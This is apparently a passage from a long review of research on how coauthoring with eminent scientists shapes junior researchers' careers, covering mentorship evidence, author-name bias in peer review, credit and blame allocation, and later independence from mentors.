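The journal asked three independent experts to review the paper and retracted it on 21 December. In their *Retraction Note* (2020), AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan accepted that conclusions about coauthorship could not be extended to informal mentorship and that they had not validated their measure of mentorship quality, but maintained that their findings about coauthorship were still valid. Retraction Watch's *Nature Communications retracts much-criticized paper on mentorship* (2020) quotes an editorial in which the journal's editors wrote that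 discomfort with a paper's conclusions would not be grounds for retraction. Traag and Waltman had opposed retraction because they thought the disagreement was about interpretation and scientists should settle it through open debate.

The retraction limits what other studies can claim from coauthorship, though it doesn't refute them. Li and colleagues attributed the early-coauthor advantage to "mere coauthorship", which is what they measured, so that finding depends on how good their matching was. Their data don't show that top-cited scientists are better teachers. When Sekara and colleagues concluded that juniors learn from senior colleagues how to publish in certain journals, they inferred teaching from shared papers, the same inference the experts rejected in the retracted paper. Ma and colleagues have stronger evidence of mentorship because they relied on official records of who advised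 whom, though such records don't show how much time an adviser spent with a student.

### How much of the advantage could training explain?

Most juniors in Li and colleagues' study who had no top-cited coauthor presumably still had a doctoral supervisor who taught them how to do research. Training can therefore explain the advantage of coauthoring early with a top-cited scientist only to the extent that top-cited scientists teach better, or more often, than other senior scientists.

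Suppose half of the top-cited coauthors taught their junior coauthors, and this teaching raised citations per later paper by 20%. Juniors with top-cited coauthors would gain 10% on average. If the other juniors' senior colleagues taught as often but with half the effect, those juniors would gain 5%. Training would then produce a gap of about 5% between the groups, much smaller than the 14 to 24% that Li and colleagues found.

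These numbers are invented, and training could matter more if top-cited scientists were exceptional teachers. But Oettl's study of immunologists suggests that being highly productive and being helpful to colleagues are different things. The timing doesn't fit the training explanation well either. The students of future prizewinners trailed their peers for ten years, whereas the physicists in Kelty and colleagues' study who started out with superstar coauthors had their clearest advantage in the first ten years.

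Training therefore probably explains a modest part of the average early-coauthor advantage. It probably explains more when the top-cited coauthor is also the junior's supervisor, and very little when the two only share a long author list. Waldinger's results and the economics trial show that good senior colleagues can make a large difference, but neither effect depended on a famous coauthor.

A convincing test would randomly assign juniors to senior researchers, for example in a programme where several mentors are willing to take any admitted applicant. Some mentors would be asked to advise their juniors closely without coauthoring with them, and others to coauthor but give little advice. If training matters most, the closely advised juniors should do better on later papers that neither the mentors nor their contacts worked on, as judged by reviewers who can't see the names.

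Using career outcomes would make this test slow and expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 24% in the share of juniors who become top-cited, researchers would need to follow about 1,050 juniors in each group for twenty years. They could get an earlier answer by asking juniors to write research proposals before and after the collaboration and having experts grade them blind. Fellowship programmes can easily collect juniors' own ratings of what they learned, but these are weaker evidence because juniors may credit a mentor for progress they would have made anyway.

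Researchers would still have to track what else the mentors provided. Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026), in *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, studied recipients of NIH career development awards. Recipients linked their research mentors mainly with research outcomes such as publications and grants. Career and emotional support more often came from other people, including "connectors" and "sponsors". The study relies on recipients' own accounts and includes only people who had already won an award, but it suggests that teaching and access to opportunities are separate kinds of help that often come from different people.

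## Borrowed credibility: how a well-known name changes a paper's reception

A well-known coauthor may also help a junior researcher without teaching her anything, if the name sways referees, editors and readers. But the name can work against her, because readers may assume the famous author had the idea.

### The same manuscript under different names

For *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues sent one finance paper to referees under different names. Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, who both worked on the study, had written the paper. Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university and had 42. An editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*, who also worked on the study, invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some referees saw only Smith's name, some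 saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. They could not find out who wrote it by searching online, because Smith and Inoua had not posted or presented it anywhere.

The table shows what 313 referees recommended. All of them had agreed to review the paper before they saw any name.

| Name on the manuscript | Referees | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
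| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Reviewers recommended rejection less than half as often when the paper carried Smith's name as when it was anonymous, and over a third more often when it carried Inoua's. These recommendations matter because the journal eventually publishes 93% of the papers it invites authors to revise.

Referees who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks on all six of the publisher's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Huber and colleagues think the referees assumed that a paper by an eminent economist must be good. They doubt that the referees were doing Smith a favour, because few could have known him personally and he would not learn who they were. Referees might reasonably trust a laureate on points they can't check, but they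 could judge the figures for themselves.

Names also affect who agrees to review. When the invitation named an author, 38.5% of those who replied agreed to review Smith's paper and 28.5% agreed to review Inoua's. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name before agreeing were milder than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. In this more realistic setting, Inoua's paper still did worse than the anonymous version, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained.

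The experiment used one paper in one field, and few junior researchers have a Nobel laureate as a coauthor. It also never showed the two names together, as most journals would, so referees who saw the most successful version could not tell that Inoua had contributed. The experiment measured what a laureate's name does for a paper, but not what referees think of a junior coauthor listed beside the laureate.

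### When reviewers cannot see the names

Most evidence on how authors' names affect a paper's reception comes from comparing single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are, with double-blind review, in which they don't. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe an experiment at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not.

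"Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review" counted a paper as having a famous author if at least one author had published three or more papers at earlier meetings of the WSDM conference and at least 100 papers overall. Only 81 papers qualified. After adjustment for quality, reviewers who could see the names had 1.63 times the odds of recommending these papers. For a paper with an even chance of a positive review, that raises the chance from 50% to 62%. The margin of error runs from 1.05 to about 2.5, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. Papers from top universities and top companies also did better, with odds ratios of 1.58 and 2.10.

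One famous author was enough to help a paper, so a junior researcher listed beside a famous colleague would have benefited too. But reviewers who saw the names gave slightly lower scores on average than blind reviewers, so the names seem to have changed which papers reviewers favoured rather than making reviewers more generous.

The adjustment for quality is the weak point of this experiment. Tomkins and colleagues measured a paper's quality by the scores of its two blind reviewers, but the correlation between blind reviewers' scores for the same paper was only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers, the blind scores will capture only part of the difference. Reviewers who saw the names may notice the rest, and their higher ratings will then look like a response to the name. Studies of the early-coauthor advantage have the same problem because they match junior researchers on thin early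 records. *The role of author identities in peer review* cites published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

The two groups of reviewers may also have differed in which papers they chose. Reviewers bid on the papers they wanted to review, and those who could see authors' names bid on 22% fewer papers and tended to prefer ones from top universities and companies. A reviewer who picks a paper because she likes its authors' earlier work may also rate it more highly.

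In one of several earlier experiments that Tomkins and colleagues describe, Okike and colleagues sent an invented manuscript to an orthopaedics journal under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Reviewers who saw these names were significantly more favourable than those who did not.

Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers, under invented names and institutions, to the prestigious journals that had originally accepted them. Editors or reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under their real authors' names. Peer review is so inconsistent that some would probably have been rejected the second time anyway. A large machine-learning conference that sent some submissions through two parallel committees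 estimated that only 38 to 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again.

The evidence is mixed. In the late 1980s, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers submitted to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021) reports that anonymity did not significantly change acceptance rates for authors at top or lowest-ranked institutions, while authors at mid-tier institutions did better when reviewers could see their names. These results don't fit the idea that visible names mainly help the elite. However, nearly half the reviewers in the double-blind group could identify the authors anyway, according to *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024), so the experiment probably understated the effect of names.

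As its title suggests, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, a study of conference abstracts, also weighs against a strong status effect. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments are few, often cover a single journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions.

*Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* also describes a study closer to the chaperone effect, covering 21,535 papers at 71 computer science conferences. Researchers new to a conference were about twice as common at conferences with double-blind review. But the difference was largest for newcomers who were already experienced researchers, and there was none for people new to the whole field.

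Anonymous review doesn't help beginners most, although it should if reviewers were rejecting them because they didn't recognise their names. This may be because most beginners already write with someone the reviewers know, so anonymity also hides that coauthor's name. The conferences may also differ in other ways that affect who submits.

### Author reputation at machine-learning conferences

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) summarises a study of 5,027 submissions, which found that scores for the most prestigious authors fell significantly after the switch. The paper also describes a policy that encouraged but did not require authors to anonymise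 their papers, under which acceptance rose by 5.6% for low-prestige authors and fell slightly for high-prestige ones.

Double-blind review does not hide who wrote a paper if it was posted online as a preprint before review. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this in *Who Pays for Open Review?* to study more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. They compared papers that had a preprint before review began with papers that had none until after the decisions. Their main analysis rated authors' reputations by the prestige of their institutions, on a ten-tier scale.

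Ratings rose with author reputation whether or not a paper had a preprint, as they would if reputable authors wrote better papers, but they rose faster for papers with preprints. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the authors' names being visible. Across the ten reputation tiers, it was at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and about 0.14 points when they classified each paper by its most reputable author. Reviewers score in steps of two points, so a difference of 0.14 is equivalent to about one review in fifteen going up by a step.

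A shift that small will not get a poor paper accepted, but it can decide the outcome for one near the acceptance threshold, where Zhao and colleagues found the largest effects. The difference was statistically significant for the most reputable author and for the average of all the authors, but not for the first author. This pattern would be expected if reviewers responded to the senior name on a junior researcher's paper. But Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the three results differed from each other, so the differences among them could be due to chance.

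The researchers treat their estimate as an upper bound because authors who post preprints tend to come from better-known institutions. To hold paper quality constant, they had five AI models from two developers rate the same 600 submissions with different descriptions of the author. Four of the models gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a well-known researcher with over 100,000 citations rather than a little-published one.

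The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper reports an average gap of 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another for what seems to be the same set-up. The models also read the description just before the paper, which would make it more prominent than a name a human reviewer remembers from a preprint. The result still matters for human authors because, as Zhao and colleagues note, many reviews at major conferences are now written by AI or with its help.

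Their model also explains why borrowed credibility can hurt other authors. Reviewers who can't see authors' names treat every author as having an average reputation. Seeing the names helps papers by better-known authors and hurts papers by lesser-known ones. If the conference accepts a fixed number of papers, a junior researcher who gets in because of her coauthor's name displaces someone without such a coauthor.

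### Editors

At ICLR, area chairs act as editors, deciding which papers to accept after reviewers advise them. Their judgement matters most when the reviewers' scores are close to the acceptance threshold. *Bias at the Borderline* examined 10,416 such submissions from 2019 to 2025. Among papers with the same scores, area chairs accepted those with no author from a top-25 computer science institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than those with at least one.

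The gap was 3.4 points among papers with a preprint before the decision and 0.2 points among the others. A paper needed only one author at a top institution to be in the favoured group, so a junior researcher elsewhere could benefit from a coauthor's affiliation. The measure does not capture whether that coauthor was personally famous.

The gap may not be real. In a stricter test that shuffled the prestige labels at random, the gap for 2019 to 2025 was no larger than chance could produce. But a preplanned repeat of the analysis on the 2026 submissions found a gap of 2.8 points, which passed the stricter test.

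Accepted papers from less prestigious institutions were cited less than accepted papers with the same scores from top institutions, even after adjustment for the authors' earlier citation reach. If area chairs had held papers from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard, the ones they accepted should have been better. The lower citations may mean that area chairs used institutions as a rough guide to quality and were often right. Readers may also favour the same institutions, in which case citations can't settle whether area chairs applied a higher standard.

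*Reputation shortcoming in academic publishing* studied personal ties through the careers of 190 professional editors at *Nature* and 32 related journals. It compared what authors published in an editor's journal in the two years before and the two years after the editor's appointment. After the appointment, the editor's former coauthors had 2.2 times the odds of publishing there as other authors with the same number of earlier papers in the journal. Each earlier paper raised an author's odds by a similar factor, 2.6.

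These editors had spent an average of less than five years in research after their doctorates and were not eminent scientists. A tie to one of them is therefore closer to continued access than to borrowed credibility, since it depends on personal acquaintance rather than a famous name.

The study has no data on rejected papers. Its authors argue that former coauthors did not simply start submitting more after an editor's appointment, because about as many published in the journal only before the appointment as only after it. But that also suggests that the appointment let in few coauthors whom the journal had previously kept out. A conflict-of-interest policy that the journals adopted in February 2018 provides stronger evidence. For editors appointed after that, the increase for former coauthors was smaller, while the figure for other authors did not change.

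The same study found that the share of papers written entirely by newcomers fell by roughly one to two percentage points a year after a journal's launch. A newcomer was anyone who had not published in these journals for at least two years. The fall was steeper when editors had less experience, which fits the idea that they relied on familiar names.

Larger teams could cause some of the fall even if editors decide as they did before. If one author in ten is already known to the journals, a team of four has a 66% chance of being all newcomers, and a team of eight has a 43% chance.

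### Getting the paper read

A name can also affect whether anyone opens a paper. *Status, Quality, and Attention* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2011) uses a natural experiment at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer organisation that develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a proposal, and the organisation announces new ones by email. During a period of unusually many submissions, the emails replaced some authors' names with "et al."

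The emails hid names during busy periods, which may differ from quiet ones, so Simcoe and Waguespack compared the effect of hiding a high-status author's name with the effect of hiding a low-status author's name. They estimated that names accounted for up to three quarters of the difference in publication rates between high-status and low-status authors' proposals. For example, if 20% of high-status authors' proposals and 8% of the others were published when the emails showed the names, the gap would shrink from 12 points to as little as 3 when the emails hid them.

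Anyone who opened a proposal could still see who had written it, so the effect probably came from how people chose what to read. Proposals by high-status authors also got more discussion on the organisation's email lists, which may have helped those authors improve them. If so, a well-known name could lead to a better paper as well as a more visible one, because the junior coauthor would get useful criticism that a team of unknowns would not. Some of that benefit would remain even if the paper were later reviewed blind.

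The effect of names disappeared for proposals that had already been screened and received closer scrutiny. This suggests that people rely on names mainly when they have too many papers to read and little other information to judge them by.

The study measured whether standards proposals were published, but reputation also affects how often scientific papers are cited. Siler and colleagues describe earlier research showing that when scientists win prominent awards, their previous papers collect more citations, although the papers have not changed.

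### Who gets the credit

Once people have read the paper, the famous name may become a disadvantage for the junior coauthor. The Nobel laureates Merton quoted noticed that readers remembered them and forgot their coauthors.

Shen and Barabási (2014), in *Collective credit allocation in science*, proposed a way of estimating how the scientific community divides the credit for a joint paper. They ignore the order of the authors and look at the papers that cite it. If these papers also cite much of one author's other work, that author is probably the one whom the field associates with the subject. An author's credit is

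c_i = Σ_j A_ij × s_j

where s_j is the number of these citing papers that also cite paper j, and A_ij is author i's share of paper j. The sum includes the joint paper itself. With equal shares, each author of a two-author paper gets half.

For instance, a junior researcher called Adams and an eminent scientist called Brown write a paper that ten other papers cite. Six of the ten also cite an earlier paper that Brown wrote alone, and two cite a paper that Adams wrote with a third person.

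| Paper | Citing papers that cite it | Credit to Adams | Credit to Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Brown's earlier paper | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Adams's paper with a third person | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 11 |

Adams gets 6/17, or 35% of the credit, even if she did all the work. Her share can rise if she then writes a paper alone on the same subject. If ten more papers cite the joint paper, 12 of the 20 that now cite it also cite her new one, and the other counts stay the same, her total rises to 23 and Brown's to 16. Adams then gets 59% of the credit for the same joint paper.

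Shen and Barabási tested the method on multi-author papers that had led to Nobel prizes. It identified the laureates in about four out of five cases, regardless of where their names appeared in the author list. This is good evidence that the method captures reputation, but Nobel committees also favour people who are known for a subject, so the result does not show that the method assigns credit fairly.

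By this logic, a junior researcher will find it hardest to get credit for a paper on a subject her coauthor is already famous for, because readers will keep citing the coauthor's other papers alongside it. She will find it easier if the subject is new to both of them, or if she continues with it and the coauthor doesn't. This may partly explain why the mentees in Xing and colleagues' study did well when they began in an area that was secondary for their mentor.

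### Who takes the blame

*The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens to citations of researchers' earlier work after a journal retracts one of their papers. Citations to eminent coauthors' earlier papers hardly fell. Citations to less eminent coauthors' earlier papers fell substantially, especially if they had written the retracted paper with someone eminent. One might expect the opposite if a famous coauthor takes most of the credit for a good paper.

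Jin and colleagues suggest that peers update their beliefs rationally after a retraction. Suppose the retraction means that at least one of a paper's two authors was careless. Before it, peers thought there was a 5% chance that the eminent author was careless and a 30% chance that the junior author was, because they knew less about her. The chance that at least one of them was careless was therefore 1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 33.5%. After the retraction, the probability of carelessness rises to 0.05/0.335, or 15%, for the eminent author and 0.30/0.335, or 90%, for the junior author.

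If the junior had instead written the paper with another unknown researcher, each would have ended up at 0.30/0.51, or 59%. A retraction therefore hurts her more when her coauthor is famous than when her coauthor is equally unknown, even if she did nothing wrong.

By contrast, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) found in *The Career Effects of Scandal* that eminent scientists lost more citations than less distinguished ones after retractions for misconduct, with no difference after honest mistakes. But they followed faculty members, so the results apply less directly to students and postdoctoral researchers. Retractions are also rare, so this risk matters less to most junior researchers than the ordinary division of credit.

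### When the name helps the junior

A well-known name seems to help most when a paper is plausible but not obviously outstanding, and when the people judging it have little time and can see who wrote it. The 43-point gap between the laureate and the novice is therefore a poor guide to ordinary cases. At ICLR, where review is officially double-blind, the comparable effects are a fraction of a rating point and perhaps a few percentage points in acceptance rate.

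*The present and future of peer review* points out that even small biases can add up. If a well-known name raised a paper's chances by 10% at each of three stages, such as getting past the editor, persuading the referees and attracting readers, its overall chances would be 33% higher. A junior researcher who starts with one such paper may then get a better job, and she would keep that benefit when she publishes without the famous coauthor.

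A well-known coauthor's name can directly affect only the papers it appears on. If borrowed credibility worked only in this way, the advantage should disappear on papers without the famous coauthor. It largely did in Kelty and colleagues' comparison with early innovators, but not in Li and colleagues' study, so either the early visibility had lasting effects or something else, such as ability or training, contributed.

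A junior author's contribution is most likely to go unnoticed when she is one of many middle authors, when the famous coauthor already dominates the subject, or when she publishes nothing more on it. None of the experiments on author names tracked how much this affected junior authors' careers.

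## After the first papers: inherited collaborators and independence

Continued access to senior scientists could extend the advantage to papers that the first senior coauthor had nothing to do with. Suppose a doctoral student writes a paper with an eminent biologist, who introduces her to a colleague at another university. She writes two papers with the colleague, who later recommends her for a job. There she runs her own projects, and after some years other senior scientists approach her because of her own work. Li and colleagues' data fit the middle of this sequence, since juniors with an early top-cited coauthor later worked with other top-cited scientists more often than their matched peers did.

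The effect of a single good start can also fade. Suppose 60% of juniors who have a senior coauthor in one three-year period have one again in the next, compared with 20% of those who don't. Of 100 juniors who begin with a senior coauthor, 60 have one in the second period, 44 in the third, and about 38 in the fourth. Of 100 who begin without one, 20, 28, and about 31 do, so the head start has almost gone after a decade.

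The advantage of coauthoring with an established researcher lasts longer if it leads to something the junior researcher doesn't have to earn again, such as a permanent job or a paper that keeps collecting citations. But a difference in ability would also produce a gap that never closes, so a lasting advantage is not in itself evidence of continued access through the senior coauthor.

### Keeping the mentor's collaborators

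*Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026) examines which students inherit an adviser's contacts. The study linked 250,838 people who received American doctorates between 2006 and 2019 to their advisers. It counted a student as inheriting a collaborator if, within five years of graduating, she published without her adviser but with someone who had written with both of them during her doctorate. Most students did not inherit any collaborators.

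Advisers counted as early-career if they were within ten years of their own doctorate for most of the student's training, mid-career if they were within twenty, and late-career after that. Students of late-career advisers had higher odds of inheriting a collaborator than students of early-career advisers, by 24% in mathematics and computing, 21% in the natural sciences, 18% in engineering and 14% in the social sciences. These differences are modest. If 20% of early-career advisers' students inherited a collaborator, 24% higher odds would mean that about 24% of late-career advisers' students did.

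Late-career advisers usually know more people, but that doesn't seem to fully explain why their students inherit more collaborators. After Hong and colleagues adjusted for the advisers' collaboration records, the differences remained in every field except the social sciences. In medicine and health, students of early-career advisers inherited more. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because medical research involves large teams. Early-career advisers' students have more coauthors per paper, so they have more chances to keep at least one.

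Zeng and colleagues examined whether keeping these collaborators is associated with later success. Their data cover 239,931 mentor–mentee pairs in the biosciences who had coauthored at least one paper before the mentee graduated, though missing information limited the main regressions to at most 56,070 pairs. They measured success by the number of papers a mentee published each year in 6,847 highly cited journals, about 2.6% of all journals. Because papers often appear long after the work is done, they counted everything published up to three years after graduation as part of training.

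They measured the share of other coauthors on a mentee's papers with her mentor who published with her again after training. If a mentee and her mentor wrote with ten other people and she later published with two of them, she kept 20%. The average was 11.5% over the first five years after training, and more than half of the mentees kept none. Another table in the paper gives averages of 55 to 70% for the same measure, so the true level is uncertain.

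Each additional ten percentage points in the share of collaborators kept was associated with 7.2% more papers in highly cited journals over the first five years, and 4.8% more over twenty. Part of this association arises because people who publish a lot have more chances to write with an old coauthor again. So Zeng and colleagues also measured kept collaborators only in the first three years after training and counted papers only from later years. Ten more points were then associated with 5.4% more papers in years 4 to 10 and 2.8% more in years 6 to 20. Collaborators were measured before papers here, but people who are productive early tend to stay productive, so the result doesn't show that the collaborators caused the difference.

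Keeping research topics had a less consistent relationship with success. Mentees who kept more of their training topics in the first three years published more in highly cited journals afterwards. But over twenty years, each additional ten points of kept topics went with 17% fewer such papers. Familiar topics may help new researchers get started and later limit them, but the twenty-year comparison measures topics and papers over the same years, so it can't show which came first.

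### Papers written with the mentor

Zeng and colleagues also calculated the share of each mentee's training papers that were coauthored with the mentor. This share was about half a standard deviation higher for mentees who published in highly cited journals during training than for similar mentees who did not.

After training, the relationship reversed. Mentees who went on to publish in highly cited journals had written 34% of their training papers with their mentor, compared with 49% for matched mentees who did not. Among those who did publish in such journals, each additional ten percentage points in that share was associated with 4.0% fewer papers in those journals per year over the first five years and 2.3% fewer over twenty.

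Of the mentees in the study, 27% published in highly cited journals during training but did not publish in them at a higher rate afterwards. Another 13% published in them only after training.

A mentor can help a student publish in a highly cited journal by providing a good question, money, experience with referees and a name that editors know. The student loses some of this help when she leaves, and if the mentor always chose the questions, she has had little practice at choosing them herself. Zeng and colleagues suggest that work with a mentor may be hard to carry into an independent career, but they did not measure independence directly.

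The reversal could also appear if working closely with a mentor did no harm. Suppose such work adds one paper in a highly cited journal to a student's record and has no other effect. Two students finish training with three such papers each, but only the first worked closely with a mentor. She would have had two without his help, so the second student is probably the stronger researcher and will probably publish more later. Zeng and colleagues' regressions partly make this comparison, because they adjust for how often mentees published in these journals during training.

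The study is observational, and Zeng and colleagues warn that its results "should not be used to recommend less mentor collaboration or smaller groups."

*Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (Rosenfeld and Maksimov, 2022) did make such a recommendation. Rosenfeld's department chair had reprimanded him for continuing to publish with his doctoral adviser, and he could find no research on whether this harms a career. He and Maksimov followed 3,401 computer scientists who had at least five active years after their doctorates. They calculated the share of each person's papers written with the adviser each year, then used an algorithm to group people whose shares changed in similar ways.

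| When they stopped publishing with their adviser | Researchers | Share of doctoral papers written with the adviser | h-index after 5 years | Citations after 5 years | h-index after 10 years | Citations after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost at once | 1,950 | 49% | 24 | 2,311 | 38 | 4,520 |
| Gradually, over about 5 years | 1,155 | 61% | 22 | 1,924 | 36 | 3,682 |
| Still publishing together often | 296 | 69% | 20 | 1,622 | 32 | 2,541 |

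The ten-year figures come from a smaller group of 993 researchers, only 30 of whom were still publishing often with their advisers. Those who stopped doing so almost at once did significantly better than both other groups on the measures shown here, and the other two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

The third group's advisers had h-indexes 9 to 10% higher than those of the other advisers, so a poorer choice of adviser is unlikely to explain the gap. The first two groups had similar advisers, and Rosenfeld and Maksimov infer from this that the researchers in them had similar potential. But similar advisers can have students of very different ability, and the first group had already written about half of its doctoral papers without the adviser.

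They also found that the third group had careers about 10% shorter. But these researchers had graduated an average of 1.5 years more recently, which is 10% of a 15-year career, so their careers may look shorter only because they started later. Their papers may also have had less time to collect citations.

### Large and small research groups

Students in large groups share their mentor's limited time with more people. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, studied how this affects careers in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They defined a mentee's group as everyone who graduated under the same mentor within five years of her, and compared the largest and smallest quarters of groups in each year. A mentee "survived" in academia if she trained at least one mentee of her own within 25 years.

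In the 1990s, mentees from large groups had survival rates in academia 30 to 40% lower than those from small groups. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* gives 1990 survival rates in physics of 61% for small groups and 33% for large ones, a relative difference of 46%. The study appeared in a journal three years later as Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups*. Slashdot's *Study reveals lab size impacts PhD students' academic careers* describes the published version as covering 1.5 million scientists and gives the difference as 38 to 48% between the 1980s and 1995.

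Among mentees who stayed in academia, those from large groups did better than those from small ones, with more citations a year and more mentees of their own. In physics, they were once overrepresented among the most cited scientists by 38%, although this later fell to 18%.

A mentee who doesn't know whether she will survive has to weigh the two results against each other. With the 1990 physics rates, survivors from large groups would need to train 61/33, or about 1.85, times as many students as survivors from small groups for all mentees from each to train the same number on average. Mentees from small groups trained more students on average in physics and neuroscience, but not in chemistry. A physicist or chemist who wanted to train many students still had better odds in a large group, because graduates of large groups in the early 1990s were more likely to train more than about five.

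Survivorship bias could explain why the survivors from large groups did so well, since large groups may lose more of their weaker mentees. Large groups' lower survival rate could come partly from the data. Xing and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Rosenfeld and Maksimov all used the Academic Family Tree, a database of mentors and students that volunteers build. Volunteers may record every student of a famous mentor but only those students of an obscure mentor who became academics, which would make the obscure mentor's group look smaller and more successful than it was. Xing and colleagues adjusted for mentors' publications and citations, which should reduce this bias but may not remove it.

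They think the cause is the mentor's attention. In large groups, mentees who survived had written more papers with the mentor during training than those who did not, while in small groups there was no noticeable difference. Mentees were also less likely to survive if their mentor published a lot. Those who wrote more papers with their mentor also tended to have more citations and more mentees of their own later.

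This seems to contradict Zeng and colleagues, who found that mentees who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor tended to be less successful after training. But Xing and colleagues counted the papers written with the mentor instead of calculating their share. As in Ma and colleagues' study, the share also falls when a mentee publishes more without her mentor.

The two studies disagree more clearly about group size. Zeng and colleagues found that mentees with more peers under the same mentor later published less in highly cited journals, even when only mentees who had published in those journals were compared. Xing and colleagues found that survivors from large groups were more successful. Zeng and colleagues adjusted for publications during training, which correlated with larger groups in their data, and this may explain part of the difference.

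Hong and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that attention matters. Early-career advisers are less likely to run large groups, and their students published more and were cited more, both during the doctorate and in the five years afterwards. The students still published more after adjustment for the advisers' own output.

These students were also more likely to get a faculty job in the United States within five years. Hong and colleagues report odds 16% higher than those of mid-career advisers' students and 28% higher than those of late-career advisers' students. The margins of error fit better if these percentages are how much lower the other students' odds were, in which case early-career advisers' students would have odds 19% and 38% higher.

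Hong and colleagues also conclude that older advisers help students get jobs at top universities, but their evidence for this is weak. They compared students of mid- and late-career advisers with those of early-career advisers in five fields and three tiers of university, a total of 30 comparisons. After adjusting for students' publications, they describe three significant advantages for older advisers, none in the top 10% of universities. Chance alone would produce one or two significant differences in 30 comparisons.

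Studies disagree about whether a senior adviser helps a student stay in academia. Malmgren and colleagues found that mathematicians trained more students if their own mentor had been early in his career, which agrees with the findings of Hong and colleagues. Xing and colleagues found that having an older mentor slightly improved academic survival in chemistry and neuroscience and slightly reduced it in physics. The mentees in their study graduated by 1995, whereas Hong and colleagues studied the jobs that people who graduated between 2006 and 2015 got.

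### Wider networks and the time to become a PI

A junior researcher who keeps only her mentor's collaborators will have coauthors who mostly know each other. *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* measures this with the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among a person's coauthors who have also written together. Four coauthors make six pairs, so if three have written together, the coefficient is 0.5. A student whose coauthors all belong to one laboratory may have a coefficient close to 1.

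The study followed 35,708 physicists from the fifth to the fifteenth year of their careers and excluded anyone who became a PI in the first five years. It adjusted each person's clustering coefficient and number of coauthors for how much they had published. An algorithm then sorted the physicists into ten patterns of change in the two measures.

The physicists most likely to become PIs started with coauthors who had few links to each other, then quickly built a tighter network while adding more coauthors than expected. They also published the most and had the most citations per paper. Physicists who started with tightly linked coauthors did better if their networks loosened quickly. The successful groups had moderately clustered networks by year 15, whichever way they had started.

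A junior researcher seems to need some collaborators outside her mentor's circle as well as a stable group to work with. Physicists who had moved between countries in their first five years were more likely to start with a loose network, and moving was also associated with becoming a PI.

Among physicists whose networks were tightening, those who added many coauthors were more likely to become PIs but took longer to do so than those who added few. A wider network may not have slowed anyone down, because the average time also rises if the network helps some people become PIs late instead of never. Suppose 20 people in one group become PIs after an average of 9 years. If 20 people in another group do so equally fast and 10 others succeed after 14 years, the second group's average is 10.7 years.

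Among physicists whose networks were loosening, those who added few coauthors became principal investigators sooner and more often, but their papers were cited less.

The study's grouping method somewhat exaggerates how much the patterns matter. Its algorithm split a group only when the two halves differed significantly in at least one career outcome, so the final patterns were bound to differ in success. The study also does not establish whether networks cause success or successful people attract better networks.

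### When to publish without the senior coauthor

A student can reduce the share of papers she writes with her mentor by dropping him from some of them or by writing additional papers without him. Suppose she is on course to write four papers, all with him. If she writes two of the four without him, the share falls to 50%, but she has half as many papers with him. If she writes all four with him and two more without him, the share falls to 67% and she gives up none of his help.

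Adding papers without the mentor fits the evidence better. It would keep the number of papers with the mentor high while lowering their share of the total. Xing and colleagues found that a high number went with success, and Zeng and colleagues found that a lower share went with later success. Rosenfeld and Maksimov's averages are consistent with this. Multiplying the number of doctoral papers by the share written with the adviser gives about two joint papers both for researchers who stopped working with the adviser at once and for those who stopped gradually. The first group had about 2.1 papers without the adviser, and the second about 1.3.

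If Zeng and colleagues' estimates were causal, a fall from 100% to 67% would give mentees who publish at all in highly cited journals about 15% more papers there over their first five years. The real gain is probably smaller, because students who can write extra papers without a mentor are likely to be stronger already.

Rosenfeld and Maksimov advise young computer scientists to stop publishing with their advisers, "the sooner - the better." Their data hardly justify hurrying, since researchers who took about five years to stop had an average h-index only two points lower than those who stopped immediately. Stopping early may also hurt a new researcher more in a laboratory science, where she often still needs her mentor's equipment or samples.

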